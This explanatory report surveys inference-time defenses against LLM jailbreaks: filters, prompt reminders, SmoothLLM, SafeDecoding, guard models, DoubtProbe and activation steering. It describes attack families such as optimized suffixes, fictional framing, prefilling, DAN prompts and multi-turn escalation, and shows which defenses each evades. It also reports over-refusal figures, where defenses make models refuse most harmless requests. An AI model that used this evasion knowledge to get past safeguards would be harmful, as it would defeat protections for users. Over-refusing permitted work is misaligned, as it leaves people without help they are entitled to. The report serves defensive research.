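# Inference-time safety methods for large language models, and why they are rarely compared

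## What is an inference-time safety method, and where can it act?

An inference-time safety method is a safeguard that acts while someone is using a large language model, without changing the model's weights. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it makes these predictions. Training sets the weights, and "inference" means running the model afterward. Inference-time safety methods include a filter that rejects dangerous requests before the model receives them, a second model that checks each answer before the user gets it, and a small mathematical adjustment to the model's internal state that makes a refusal more likely. Researchers also call these methods inference-time defenses. The literature on them is already large. *Inference-Time Control for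 Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey by Bai, Liu and colleagues, draws on more than 230 papers, though these cover privacy, fairness and factual accuracy as well as safety.

### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

A prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the user's request and any instructions the developer has put in front of it. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The software company Modular gives an example in its handbook page *how does llm inference work*. OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer splits "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, including the full stop, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

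The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A transformer, the standard design, might have from 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the textbook draft *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, does further arithmetic on the result, and passes a new vector of the same length to the next layer. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" may carry information from both "chicken" and "road" after a few layers, since "it" could still refer to either. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. In the original 2017 transformer, it had 512 numbers.

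After its final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In Raschka's example in *autoregressive text generation*, the text "Every effort moves you" gains a comma, and the next round starts from that longer text. Each round depends on the previous round's token, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. A defense can therefore intervene partway through an answer. This also means that the first words of an answer influence everything after them, which attackers exploit.

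### Why add safety during use

Training updates a model's weights in response to its prediction errors, whereas at use time the model runs a fixed computation (workshop slides from LUMS, a university in Lahore, 2026).

Developers build much of a model's safety in through training. They have people rate the model's answers and adjust its weights to favor answers that score well, or they attack their own model and train it to refuse those attacks. Neither method is reliable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. In developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers given ten tries got a prompt injection (an input designed to circumvent safeguards) through about half the time. The rate was falling, and models have changed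 a lot since then.

One attraction of adding safety during use is speed. As Bai and colleagues put it, changing a model's behavior after release is often slow, costly or impossible, while deployment keeps producing problems that nobody anticipated in training: a policy changes, a country has its own legal requirement, attackers find a new trick. A developer can edit a filter's rules the same afternoon. The main model needs no retraining, so the developer doesn't have to check all over again whether it still writes good code. (The defense itself may well need training. Guard models, which are separate models that judge whether a request or an answer is allowed, learn from labeled examples like any other classifier.)

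The other reason to use inference-time methods is that they add a second layer of protection. Bengio and colleagues describe training as the first layer and deployment safeguards such as classifiers as the second, so that if one fails another may still hold. How much the second layer helps depends on whether both layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose training lets 10 of every 100 attacks through, and a filter on its own would also miss 10. If the misses are unrelated, about one attack in 100 gets past both. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that get past the model's training, all 10 still get through.

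### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank and tricks people into giving up their passwords.

A defense can act on the text of a request before the main model processes it. An input guard classifies the request as allowed or forbidden, and if it blocks the request, the main model doesn't run. Some guards only check whether the text looks statistically unusual, while others use a language model to infer the user's intent before deciding.

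If the guard allows the request, the system can still change the text that the model receives. It might put a safety instruction before the request, add a string of words optimized to protect the model, or paraphrase the request to disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording.

Once the model starts processing a request, it represents the request as activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, can estimate whether the request is harmful. A steering vector is a direction that the defense adds to the activations to make a behavior such as refusal more likely. Some defenses use a probe to decide when to add the vector.

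At each step of generation, the model scores the possible next tokens, and a defense can change those scores before the software picks a token. For the phishing request, it might favor tokens that begin a refusal over those that begin "Dear customer".

Finally, a method can act on the finished answer. An output guard judges it, often together with the request, and substitutes a stock refusal if the answer breaks the rules. Alternatively, another model revises the answer. Spotting a phishing email in an answer seems easier than predicting one from a disguised request, but the check can't run until the answer is written.

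Two papers divide this pipeline into stages. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys and tests guardrails, its term for defenses that monitor a model from outside its weights. It uses three stages: before, during and after the model's processing. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) studies how defenses combine and uses six stages. The first is training, which is outside the scope of this report. The table matches both schemes to the five places.

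| Where the defense acts | What it does | Three-stage scheme | Six-stage scheme | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Blocks or admits the request | Pre-processing | Input guard | Text of the request |
| Prompt text | Adds to or rewrites the prompt | No stage of its own | Input modification | Text of the prompt, and the ability to change it |
| Activations | Reads or shifts the internal state | Intra-processing | Inference | The model's internals |
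| Choice of next token | Changes the scores or the choice | Intra-processing | Inference | Token scores, and control over the choice |
| Finished answer | Blocks or revises the answer | Post-processing | Output refinement; output guard | Text of the answer |

The schemes don't match exactly. Wang and colleagues don't count purely prompt-based defenses as guardrails. Another method alters several copies of a prompt and compares the responses. They classify it as post-processing because its verdict depends on those responses.

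Which methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. A company that rents someone else's model over the internet has black-box access, meaning it can only send text and get text back. It can screen requests, edit prompts and check answers, but it can't read or change activations. That requires white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's internals. Activation methods are therefore available only to the model's developer and to people running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The software that runs the model must also support the intervention, according to the ACL 2025 tutorial *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*. Luo and Han tested only input guards, input modification and output guards because these require neither the weights nor retraining.

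Researchers disagree about how to classify defenses that act on the choice of the next token. Bai and colleagues count them as black-box because they leave the model's weights and activations alone. Luo and Han place them inside the model, and their definition of black-box access rules out seeing the token scores. Both classifications are defensible. In practice, a defender needs the token scores and some control over which token comes next, and a customer who receives only finished text has neither.

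Defenses can also be sorted by what they work on. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering method, distinguishes between defenses that work on text, classifiers that work on internal states, and activation steering. Classifiers that take their rules from a constitution also deserve their own name. A constitution is a written set of rules, in ordinary language, about what a system may and may not do.

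It is not always clear which methods belong in this category. The ACL tutorial's list of inference-time methods includes circuit breakers, which divert harmful internal states so that the model breaks off a harmful answer. But building one requires training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model computes. Bai and colleagues include pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights. The definition used here excludes pruning, and circuit breakers are a borderline case at best.

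### The attacks that defenses face

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give an answer that its safety rules forbid. Researchers group jailbreaks that rest on the same idea into attack families. The definitions below draw on Wang and colleagues and on Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026). Mitra has since said that the paper's experimental results are not supported, but this does not affect its descriptions of the attacks.

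- Optimized suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that a search procedure finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. GCG is the best-known example.
- Genetic or model-written prompts come out of an automated process, either an evolutionary search, as in AutoDAN, or a second language model that drafts and revises the attack, as in PAIR.
- Fictional framing places the request inside a story or a series of nested stories, as in DeepInception.
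- Disguise or encoding hides the meaning of the request, for instance in a cipher or in a language that safety training covered poorly.
- Prefilling means that the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own answer, so that the model continues from apparent agreement.
- Removal of cues keeps the harmful aim and drops the wording that gives it away.
- Multi-turn escalation starts with innocent messages and moves toward the harmful goal over the course of a conversation, as in Crescendo.

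*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) defines "triggering cues" as words or phrases with overtly negative or sensitive connotations. Some, such as "steal", have that connotation by themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught" at the end of a request, get it from context.

These attack families can be detected in different places. Even a crude check for improbable text can flag a gibberish suffix in the input, but the same check doesn't work against a fluent story. Prefilled words are in the model's turn, so a guard that reads only the user's message misses them. Multi-turn escalation can get past a guard that checks one message at a time, so some guards read the whole conversation.

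Any test therefore needs a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. In Luo and Han's threat model, for example, the attacker enters the malicious prompt directly and gets only text back. The attacker can try many times, but each attempt must succeed in a single message rather than over a conversation. A more demanding test uses adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defense. Bai and colleagues consider external controls the easiest to bypass once an attacker adapts, though this is a general judgment about the field, not a test result.

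### What researchers measure

Studies of these defenses mostly measure how many attacks they stop, how many harmless requests they block, and how much time and memory they use.

The first is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, that count as successful. A lower ASR means a stronger defense. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides what counts as success. Luo and Han note that early judges, which only looked for keywords, made frequent mistakes, and that language models used as judges still mistake failed attacks for successful ones and the reverse. Studies also define ASR differently, for example by allowing different numbers of tries per goal.

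Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard lets it through and the model then produces an answer that the judge rates harmful, so the attack success rate (ASR) measures the whole system rather than the guard alone. Suppose an input guard admits 30 of 100 attacks. The model refuses 18 of those because of its own training, and the judge rates the other 12 answers harmful. The ASR is 12%, though the guard missed 30% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that the guard admits separately, as the pass guardrail rate.

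A filter that blocks every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. This failure shows up in its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless requests that a defense flags or blocks, which is 100% here. Even a low FPR can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with an FPR of 1% blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

Over-refusal is the narrower problem of refusing harmless requests that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain prompts like this. A defense can do well on everyday requests and badly on these, so an FPR is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless requests were used to measure it.

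A defense can also make a model's answers worse without blocking anything. Utility is how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks. Luo and Han measure it with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. The result is the defended model's win rate, corrected for answer length. A safety instruction that makes every reply vague might lower the win rate while leaving the FPR at zero.

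Overhead, the extra time and memory a defense needs, is the easiest to define. Wang and colleagues subtract the average response time without the defense from the average with it, and do the same for peak memory on the graphics processors that run the model. Overhead can differ greatly between methods. The input guards in Luo and Han's tests range from a classifier with 86 million parameters (also called weights) to a model with 20 billion, more than 200 times as many. An added safety instruction needs no extra model, and a basic steering vector is just one list of numbers for each layer where the defense applies it.

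## How do prompts, filters, decoding rules and guard models block harmful answers?

### Filtering improbable text

The simplest input filters ignore what a request means and measure how improbable its wording is. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model runs over the text, and for each token the filter records the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

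perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ]

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Optimized suffixes have very high perplexity because the search that produces them selects for their effect on the model, not for readability. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the filter on 20-token GCG suffixes with five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified request in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. No suffix passed the filter on four of the models, and 1% did on the fifth. When they also optimized suffixes for low perplexity, the search rarely achieved both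 low perplexity and the intended effect on the model, though they left open whether better optimizers could.

They also tested a filter that checks the text ten tokens at a time, since fluent text can lower the perplexity of a whole prompt even when part of it is garbled. For example, if 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. With a threshold of 1,000, a filter that checks the whole prompt at once would accept it, but one that checks ten tokens at a time would reject it.

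Harmless text can also be improbable, so these filters sometimes flag it. The basic filter flagged about 6% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions and the ten-token version about 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that discards what it flags. Even a typo can make text much less probable. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045.

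Fluent attacks are a bigger problem for perplexity filters than unreadable ones. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The filter cut the success rate of GCG, whose prompts are unreadable, from 100% to 0%. It made no difference to the readable attacks, with AutoDAN and PAIR staying at 88% and DeepInception at 100%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same split in Google's Gemini models, where the attacks were instructions hidden in emails that the model retrieved.

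The most one-sided result comes from *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), which tested six defenses on six open-weight models using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts collected from public sources. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records. This is partly a result of how the prompts were chosen, since the paper's definition of a fluent jailbreak includes having ordinary perplexity. But the prompts were already public, and nobody had tuned them against the filter.

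### Changing the prompt

The simplest change to a prompt is to add a safety reminder, a short instruction to answer responsibly. Another method, in-context refusals, puts a few examples of harmful questions being refused before the request, and the model tends to imitate them. Both methods date from 2023, and each added about 1% to the time per token in Xu and colleagues' tests.

How well the reminder and the refusal examples work depends heavily on the model. On Vicuna, the reminder cut GCG's success from 100% to 42% and the refusal examples cut it to 70%, while DeepInception still succeeded every time. Llama 2, which had much stronger safety training, resisted all six attacks completely with the refusal examples. But the examples also made its ordinary answers worse, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, from 6.38 to 3.96.

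Results on newer models are broadly similar. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both reminders and refusal examples on Qwen2.5-72B, a far larger open model. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average across nine attack sets. An improved reminder reduced this to 9.7%, while refusal examples reduced it only to 20.1%. The reminder did little against DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Their success rate fell only from 43% to 38%. This isn't surprising, because a reminder is just more text in the prompt, and the attacker's text contains opposing instructions.

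A developer can search for a reminder instead of writing one by hand. The search tries many candidate strings and keeps those that make the model refuse known attacks while still answering harmless requests. The result is called an optimized defensive suffix, and Defensive Prompt Patch (2024) is an example. Attackers use the same kind of search to find strings that get past a model's refusals. A defensive suffix found this way may work less well against attacks that weren't used in the search.

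Another option is to paraphrase the request, which Jain and colleagues tried with ChatGPT in 2023. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate to 20% and PAIR's to 26%, but again did nothing against DeepInception, because the paraphrase keeps the story that contains the harmful request. Paraphrasing also nearly doubled the time per token.

### Taking a vote over altered copies

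Optimized suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defense makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a set share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. Because the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, the defense doesn't have to detect or locate a suffix. A judge then marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one.

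Let s be the chance that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer. If the copies are independent, the chance that the user gets a harmless answer is

Σ C(N, t) × sᵗ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Take five copies and s = 0.8. The chance of exactly three harmless answers is 20.5%, of four 41.0%, and of five 32.8%, for a total of 94.2%. The vote has cut the attack's chance of success from 20% to about 6%.

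If s is below one half, however, most copies still get a harmful answer, and adding copies makes a harmful result more likely.

| Copies | Harmless result if s = 0.8 | Harmless result if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% |

In the original tests on AdvBench requests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies of each prompt cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. A version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. SmoothLLM also roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, even though PAIR writes fluent prompts.

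Robey and colleagues also derived a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the attack always fails once k or more characters of the suffix change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to survive a small fraction of such changes. Both guarantees apply only to suffixes. When the whole text is a harmful request in plain English, the model can still understand it despite a few typos. Pratap and colleagues found that character noise raised the success rate of their fluent jailbreaks.

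They found a similar gap in erase-and-check, another 2023 defense with a guarantee. It deletes more and more tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version, so one of them should be the harmful request without its suffix. On fluent jailbreaks, deleting more tokens did not change the success rate because there was no suffix to delete.

Studies also disagree on how much SmoothLLM impairs a model's performance on harmless prompts. Robey and colleagues reported a modest loss on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% noise, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. They later found that answering the unaltered prompt, once the vote has cleared it, restores most of the lost instruction-following performance. In Yin and colleagues' test, by contrast, SmoothLLM let through only 0.4% of attacks but effectively refused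 95% of AlpacaEval's harmless instructions, and it took 14 times as long as the undefended model. Heavy noise might explain part of the difference, since Robey and colleagues noticed that it made models complain about "unrelated words and symbols" instead of answering.

Later versions of SmoothLLM replace the random typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, because character noise hurts ordinary answers too much. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and takes a vote on each token of the answer. Unlike SmoothLLM, this requires access to the model's internals.

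### Changing the next token's probabilities

Even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal usually remain among the model's likely first tokens. Xu and colleagues found that under a GCG attack, Vicuna's most probable first token was "Sure", but "Sorry" was still near the top of the list. Their 2024 method, SafeDecoding, raises the probability of such refusal tokens.

It needs a second model, which they call the expert. They made it by fine-tuning a copy of the original on refusals to 36 harmful questions. The original's own weights stay as they were, though the defense does involve some training. At each step, SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that rank high in both models, and gives each one a new value:

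new value = p(original) + α × [p(expert) − p(original)]

It then rescales the values so they add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the original model's probabilities, and setting it to 1 gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which exaggerates the changes made by fine-tuning.

Suppose only three tokens are left, with the invented probabilities below. For "Sure", the calculation is 0.50 + 3 × (0.36 − 0.50) = 0.08.

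| First token | Original | Expert | SafeDecoding, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The expert gives "Sorry" only a slightly higher probability than "Sure", but the mixture makes it by far the most likely choice. (If the two models' probabilities differ more, the value for "Sure" falls below zero, and software that samples at random must treat it as zero.) On a harmless request, the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, so the mixture stays close to the original model.

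SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens and then leaves the original model to continue, so it adds just 7% to Vicuna's time per token and 3% to Llama 2's. On Vicuna, it cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR to 4% and those of AutoDAN and DeepInception to 0%. These rates come from a keyword judge that counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, which favors a method that pushes the model to open with one. But GPT-4's harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell across the six attacks, from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied.

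The opposite approach is to subtract a dangerous model. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, in *SafeInfer*, published in 2025, fine-tuned a model on harmful answers so that its probabilities show what to avoid. SafeInfer first shifts the target model's activations toward refusal, a technique that belongs to the next section. For each token it then takes the higher of the target's and the harmful model's probabilities, rescales these numbers to add up to 1, and calls the result C. The final value is

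new value = p(target) − λ × C

with λ = 0.99 in their tests. Give the target the original probabilities from the table, and let the harmful model assign 0.90 to "Sure", 0.06 to "Sorry" and 0.04 to "I". The higher values are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14. After the subtraction, "Sure" has about −0.14, "Sorry" 0.09 and "I" 0.06, so "Sorry" wins.

On AdvBench requests to Llama 2, SafeInfer reduced GCG's success rate from 37% to 7% and PAIR's from 52% to 2%, with GPT-4 as the judge. It did less for Mistral-7B, where harmful requests with no jailbreak still succeeded 22% of the time, down from 65%. Banerjee and colleagues also report that SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18% to 80%, while SafeInfer raised it only to 20%. Their description of how they counted refusals seems to contain a slip, so these figures deserve some caution. MT-Bench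 wouldn't reveal this kind of over-refusal because it contains few requests that look dangerous.

### Guard models

Most guard models are themselves language models. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. WildGuard, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a request and an answer and gives three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The third verdict also makes it useful for measuring over-refusal. Since 2025, reasoning guards have written out their reasoning before the verdict, which takes more time but lets a developer see the reasons for it. Some of them accept a policy written by the developer, which makes them similar to the classifiers built from a constitution.

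Guards can miss attacks unlike those in their training data. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-72B from 23.7% to 8.8%, but DAN prompts still succeeded 33% of the time. The guard caused refusals on 10% of AlpacaEval's instructions and only 0.4% of OR-Bench's, which is odd because OR-Bench's prompts are the ones meant to look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 caused refusals on 83% of AlpacaEval's instructions. It seems unlikely that anyone would deploy a guard that blocks so many everyday requests, so the test setup may be at fault.

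A guard can do better by judging the answer, because an attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer must contain something usable for the attack to succeed, and the guard can look for that directly. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that applying Llama Guard 3 to the answers of 13 models cut attack success by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points, regardless of the suffix's style.

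Xu and colleagues found the same advantage on fluent attacks when they tested self-examination, a 2023 method in which the model checks its own finished answer for harm. On Vicuna, it cut AutoDAN's success rate from 88% to 4% and PAIR's from 88% to 12%. The perplexity filter had missed both attacks entirely. DeepInception still succeeded 88% of the time, perhaps because its answers are stories too. The method also depends on how well the model judges harm. Llama 2 flagged so many of its own harmless answers that its MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31.

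Even a guard that follows the whole conversation can miss an attack. Pratap and colleagues built a monitor that scores every turn, adds up the evidence and stops the chat at a threshold. It did not stop the chat in 88% of successful jailbreaks, because the attackers had spread the harmful goal so thinly across turns that there was little evidence to add up.

### DoubtProbe: checking what a rewrite loses

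DoubtProbe (June 2026) needs only the text of the request, which it checks for signs of concealment as well as harm. Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but scatter or repackage it, so a summary of such a request is likely to lose something important.

DoubtProbe prompts a general-purpose model to break the request down into a structured list of its parts, rebuild the request from that list alone, and then compare the rebuilt version with the original. If someone hides the phishing request inside a programming exercise, the list might contain only "complete this program", and the rebuilt request would be an ordinary coding task. The comparison would then show that the material about the bank was missing. DoubtProbe also checks the original request separately for harmful intent, and blocks the request if either this check or the comparison fails.

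On Qwen2.5-72B, average attack success fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, and the system refused 2.2% of AlpacaEval prompts and 1.6% of OR-Bench prompts. In the hardest category of CodeAttack, which hides requests in programming tasks, success fell from 97% to 0.2%. The paper reports an overall CodeAttack success rate of 15% for the undefended model. That can't be right if the five categories are equally large, as the paper says, because this category alone would bring the overall rate to at least 19%. Correcting the figure would change the 23.7% average by only about one point. Because the checks run while the main model writes its answer, they added a delay of only 5%. The system holds the answer back until they finish.

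Both checks are necessary. Removing the direct check for harmful intent raised PAIR's success rate from 5% to 34%, and removing the rebuilding step raised CodeAttack's from 0.1% to 9%. The defense is weakest against DAN prompts, which still succeed 25% of the time because the summary preserves all of a coherent role-play.

Those figures come from fixed sets of prompts. Yin and colleagues also tested the defense against three automated attacks that revised their prompts while it was running, using 100 harmful goals. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreaks, succeeded on 4% of the goals, PAIR on 10% and a version of AutoDAN on 22%.

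## How does activation steering make a model refuse?

Activation steering shifts a model's activations partway through its computation, so that the model refuses a request it would otherwise have complied with. Guards and filters, by contrast, work from outside the model.

### Computing a refusal vector

The usual recipe is a subtraction. The defender runs the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and on harmless prompts that it answers, and records the activation of each prompt's last token at one layer. The refusal vector v is the average over the harmful prompts minus the average over the harmless ones. During use, the software adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer, and the later layers continue from the result:

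h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering.

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 0) and (7, 2), with an average of (6, 1), and three harmless prompts give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with an average of (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives v = (4, −1). Suppose also that this model refuses whenever the first number is above 4. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the request's activation is (3, 1), and the model complies. With α = 0.4, steering changes the activation to (3, 1) + 0.4 × (4, −1) = (4.6, 0.6), and the model refuses.

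The method relies on the model already refusing plain harmful requests. Whatever makes it refuse them should show up in the difference between the two averages, and steering adds it back when a jailbreak has suppressed it.

Other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts also end up in v. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, v also contains the difference between weapons and cooking. *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) therefore uses harmless prompts on similar topics. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by giving the same harmless instruction two endings, one that begins a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and one that begins an answer ("Sure! Let me"). Combining 100 instructions with 100 pairs of endings gives 10,000 contrasting pairs.

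How well a steering vector works depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant responses from each. They scored each vector by how often it could switch the model between refusing and complying at some steering strength. On Tülu 3 8B, an open model with public training data, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The best dataset came from the model's own fine-tuning data, which fits the paper's claim that such data makes the strongest vectors. But HH-RLHF, which was not part of the fine-tuning data, scored 0.98 and beat the other two datasets that came from it.

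Guérand and Nguyen also doubt that one average is enough. A model may represent refusals of different kinds of prompt in different regions of its activation space, so an average over all of them may not point clearly at any one region. They instead cluster the harmful activations and build the vector from the clusters. They claim only that this method is easier to inspect, not that it steers better than the best existing methods.

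### Choosing the layer and the strength

No formula gives the right layer, so researchers try several. Guérand and Nguyen search the middle and late layers. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, test layers 14, 20, 25 and 31 in models with layers numbered 0 to 31. Layer 14 gives the largest drop in unsafe answers in five of the six cases in their main results. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steers at the last layer. Lee and colleagues steer at many layers at once and compute a separate vector for each. In a small Qwen model with 24 layers, they use layers 10 to 20.

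The steering strength, α, is also chosen by trial and error. It must be large enough to change the response but not so large that the text becomes incoherent. *PatchBench* (2026) picks the value that produces the most refusals on a validation set, a group of prompts kept aside for tuning, without distorting the responses too much. Values of α aren't comparable between models because α only has meaning relative to the length of v and of the activations. Lee and colleagues, for example, used 1.1 for one model and 26 for another. Bodin and colleagues make α easier to interpret by scaling v to length 1, so that α is the distance the activation moves.

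### Why steering every request causes over-refusal

In the example above, α = 0.4 stops the jailbreak, but it also moves the harmless request's activation from (3, 3) to (4.6, 2.6), so the model refuses that request too. At α = 0.2, the first number is 3.8 for both requests, and the model answers both. No value of α can separate them, because both start with the same first number and steering adds the same amount to each. At α = 1, the model refuses even the request whose activation started at (1, 1).

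This also happens in real models. When Lee and colleagues steered every request, six of their seven models refused between 81% and 99% of harmless instructions, and the seventh refused 46%.

Two 2024 methods address this by refining v itself. Surgical subtracts the component associated with mistaken refusals, and Jailbreak Antidote uses statistical analysis to isolate the most relevant part. Both still steer the model with the same vector for every request. The next two methods make the steering depend on the request.

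### CAST: steering only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, adds a second vector c that represents a type of prompt, such as harmful ones. It compares the activation with c and adds the refusal vector only if the comparison meets a condition:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj h)) × αv

Here proj h is the projection of h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. It equals c × (c·h)/(c·c), where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. The function sim is cosine similarity, sim(a, b) = (a·b)/(|a| |b|), where |a| is the length of a. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

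The similarity is |c·h| / (|c| |h|), the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so it depends on the activation's direction but not its length. In the example, let c also be (4, −1). The jailbreak at (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.84, while all three harmless activations have a similarity of 0.51 because they point in the same direction. With θ = 0.7, CAST steers the jailbreak but does not steer the harmless requests.

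In practice, Lee and colleagues use the tanh function to squeeze each number in the projection into the range from −1 to 1, which makes the switch more predictable. They also allow CAST to steer when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it, as it does in the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, where the threshold is 0.048 at layer 7. An automated search over the first half of the layers picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts.

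Lee and colleagues compute the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, rather than simply subtracting one average from another. For c, the examples are 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories and 4,050 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection.

CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and a reimplementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does the same. If the condition holds, CAST adds v at every token of the answer. Checking only once takes little compute, but it means CAST won't add v if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

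Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows refusal rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: steer all | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: steer all | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
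| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

CAST keeps most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and removes nearly all of the over-refusal. For comparison, the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

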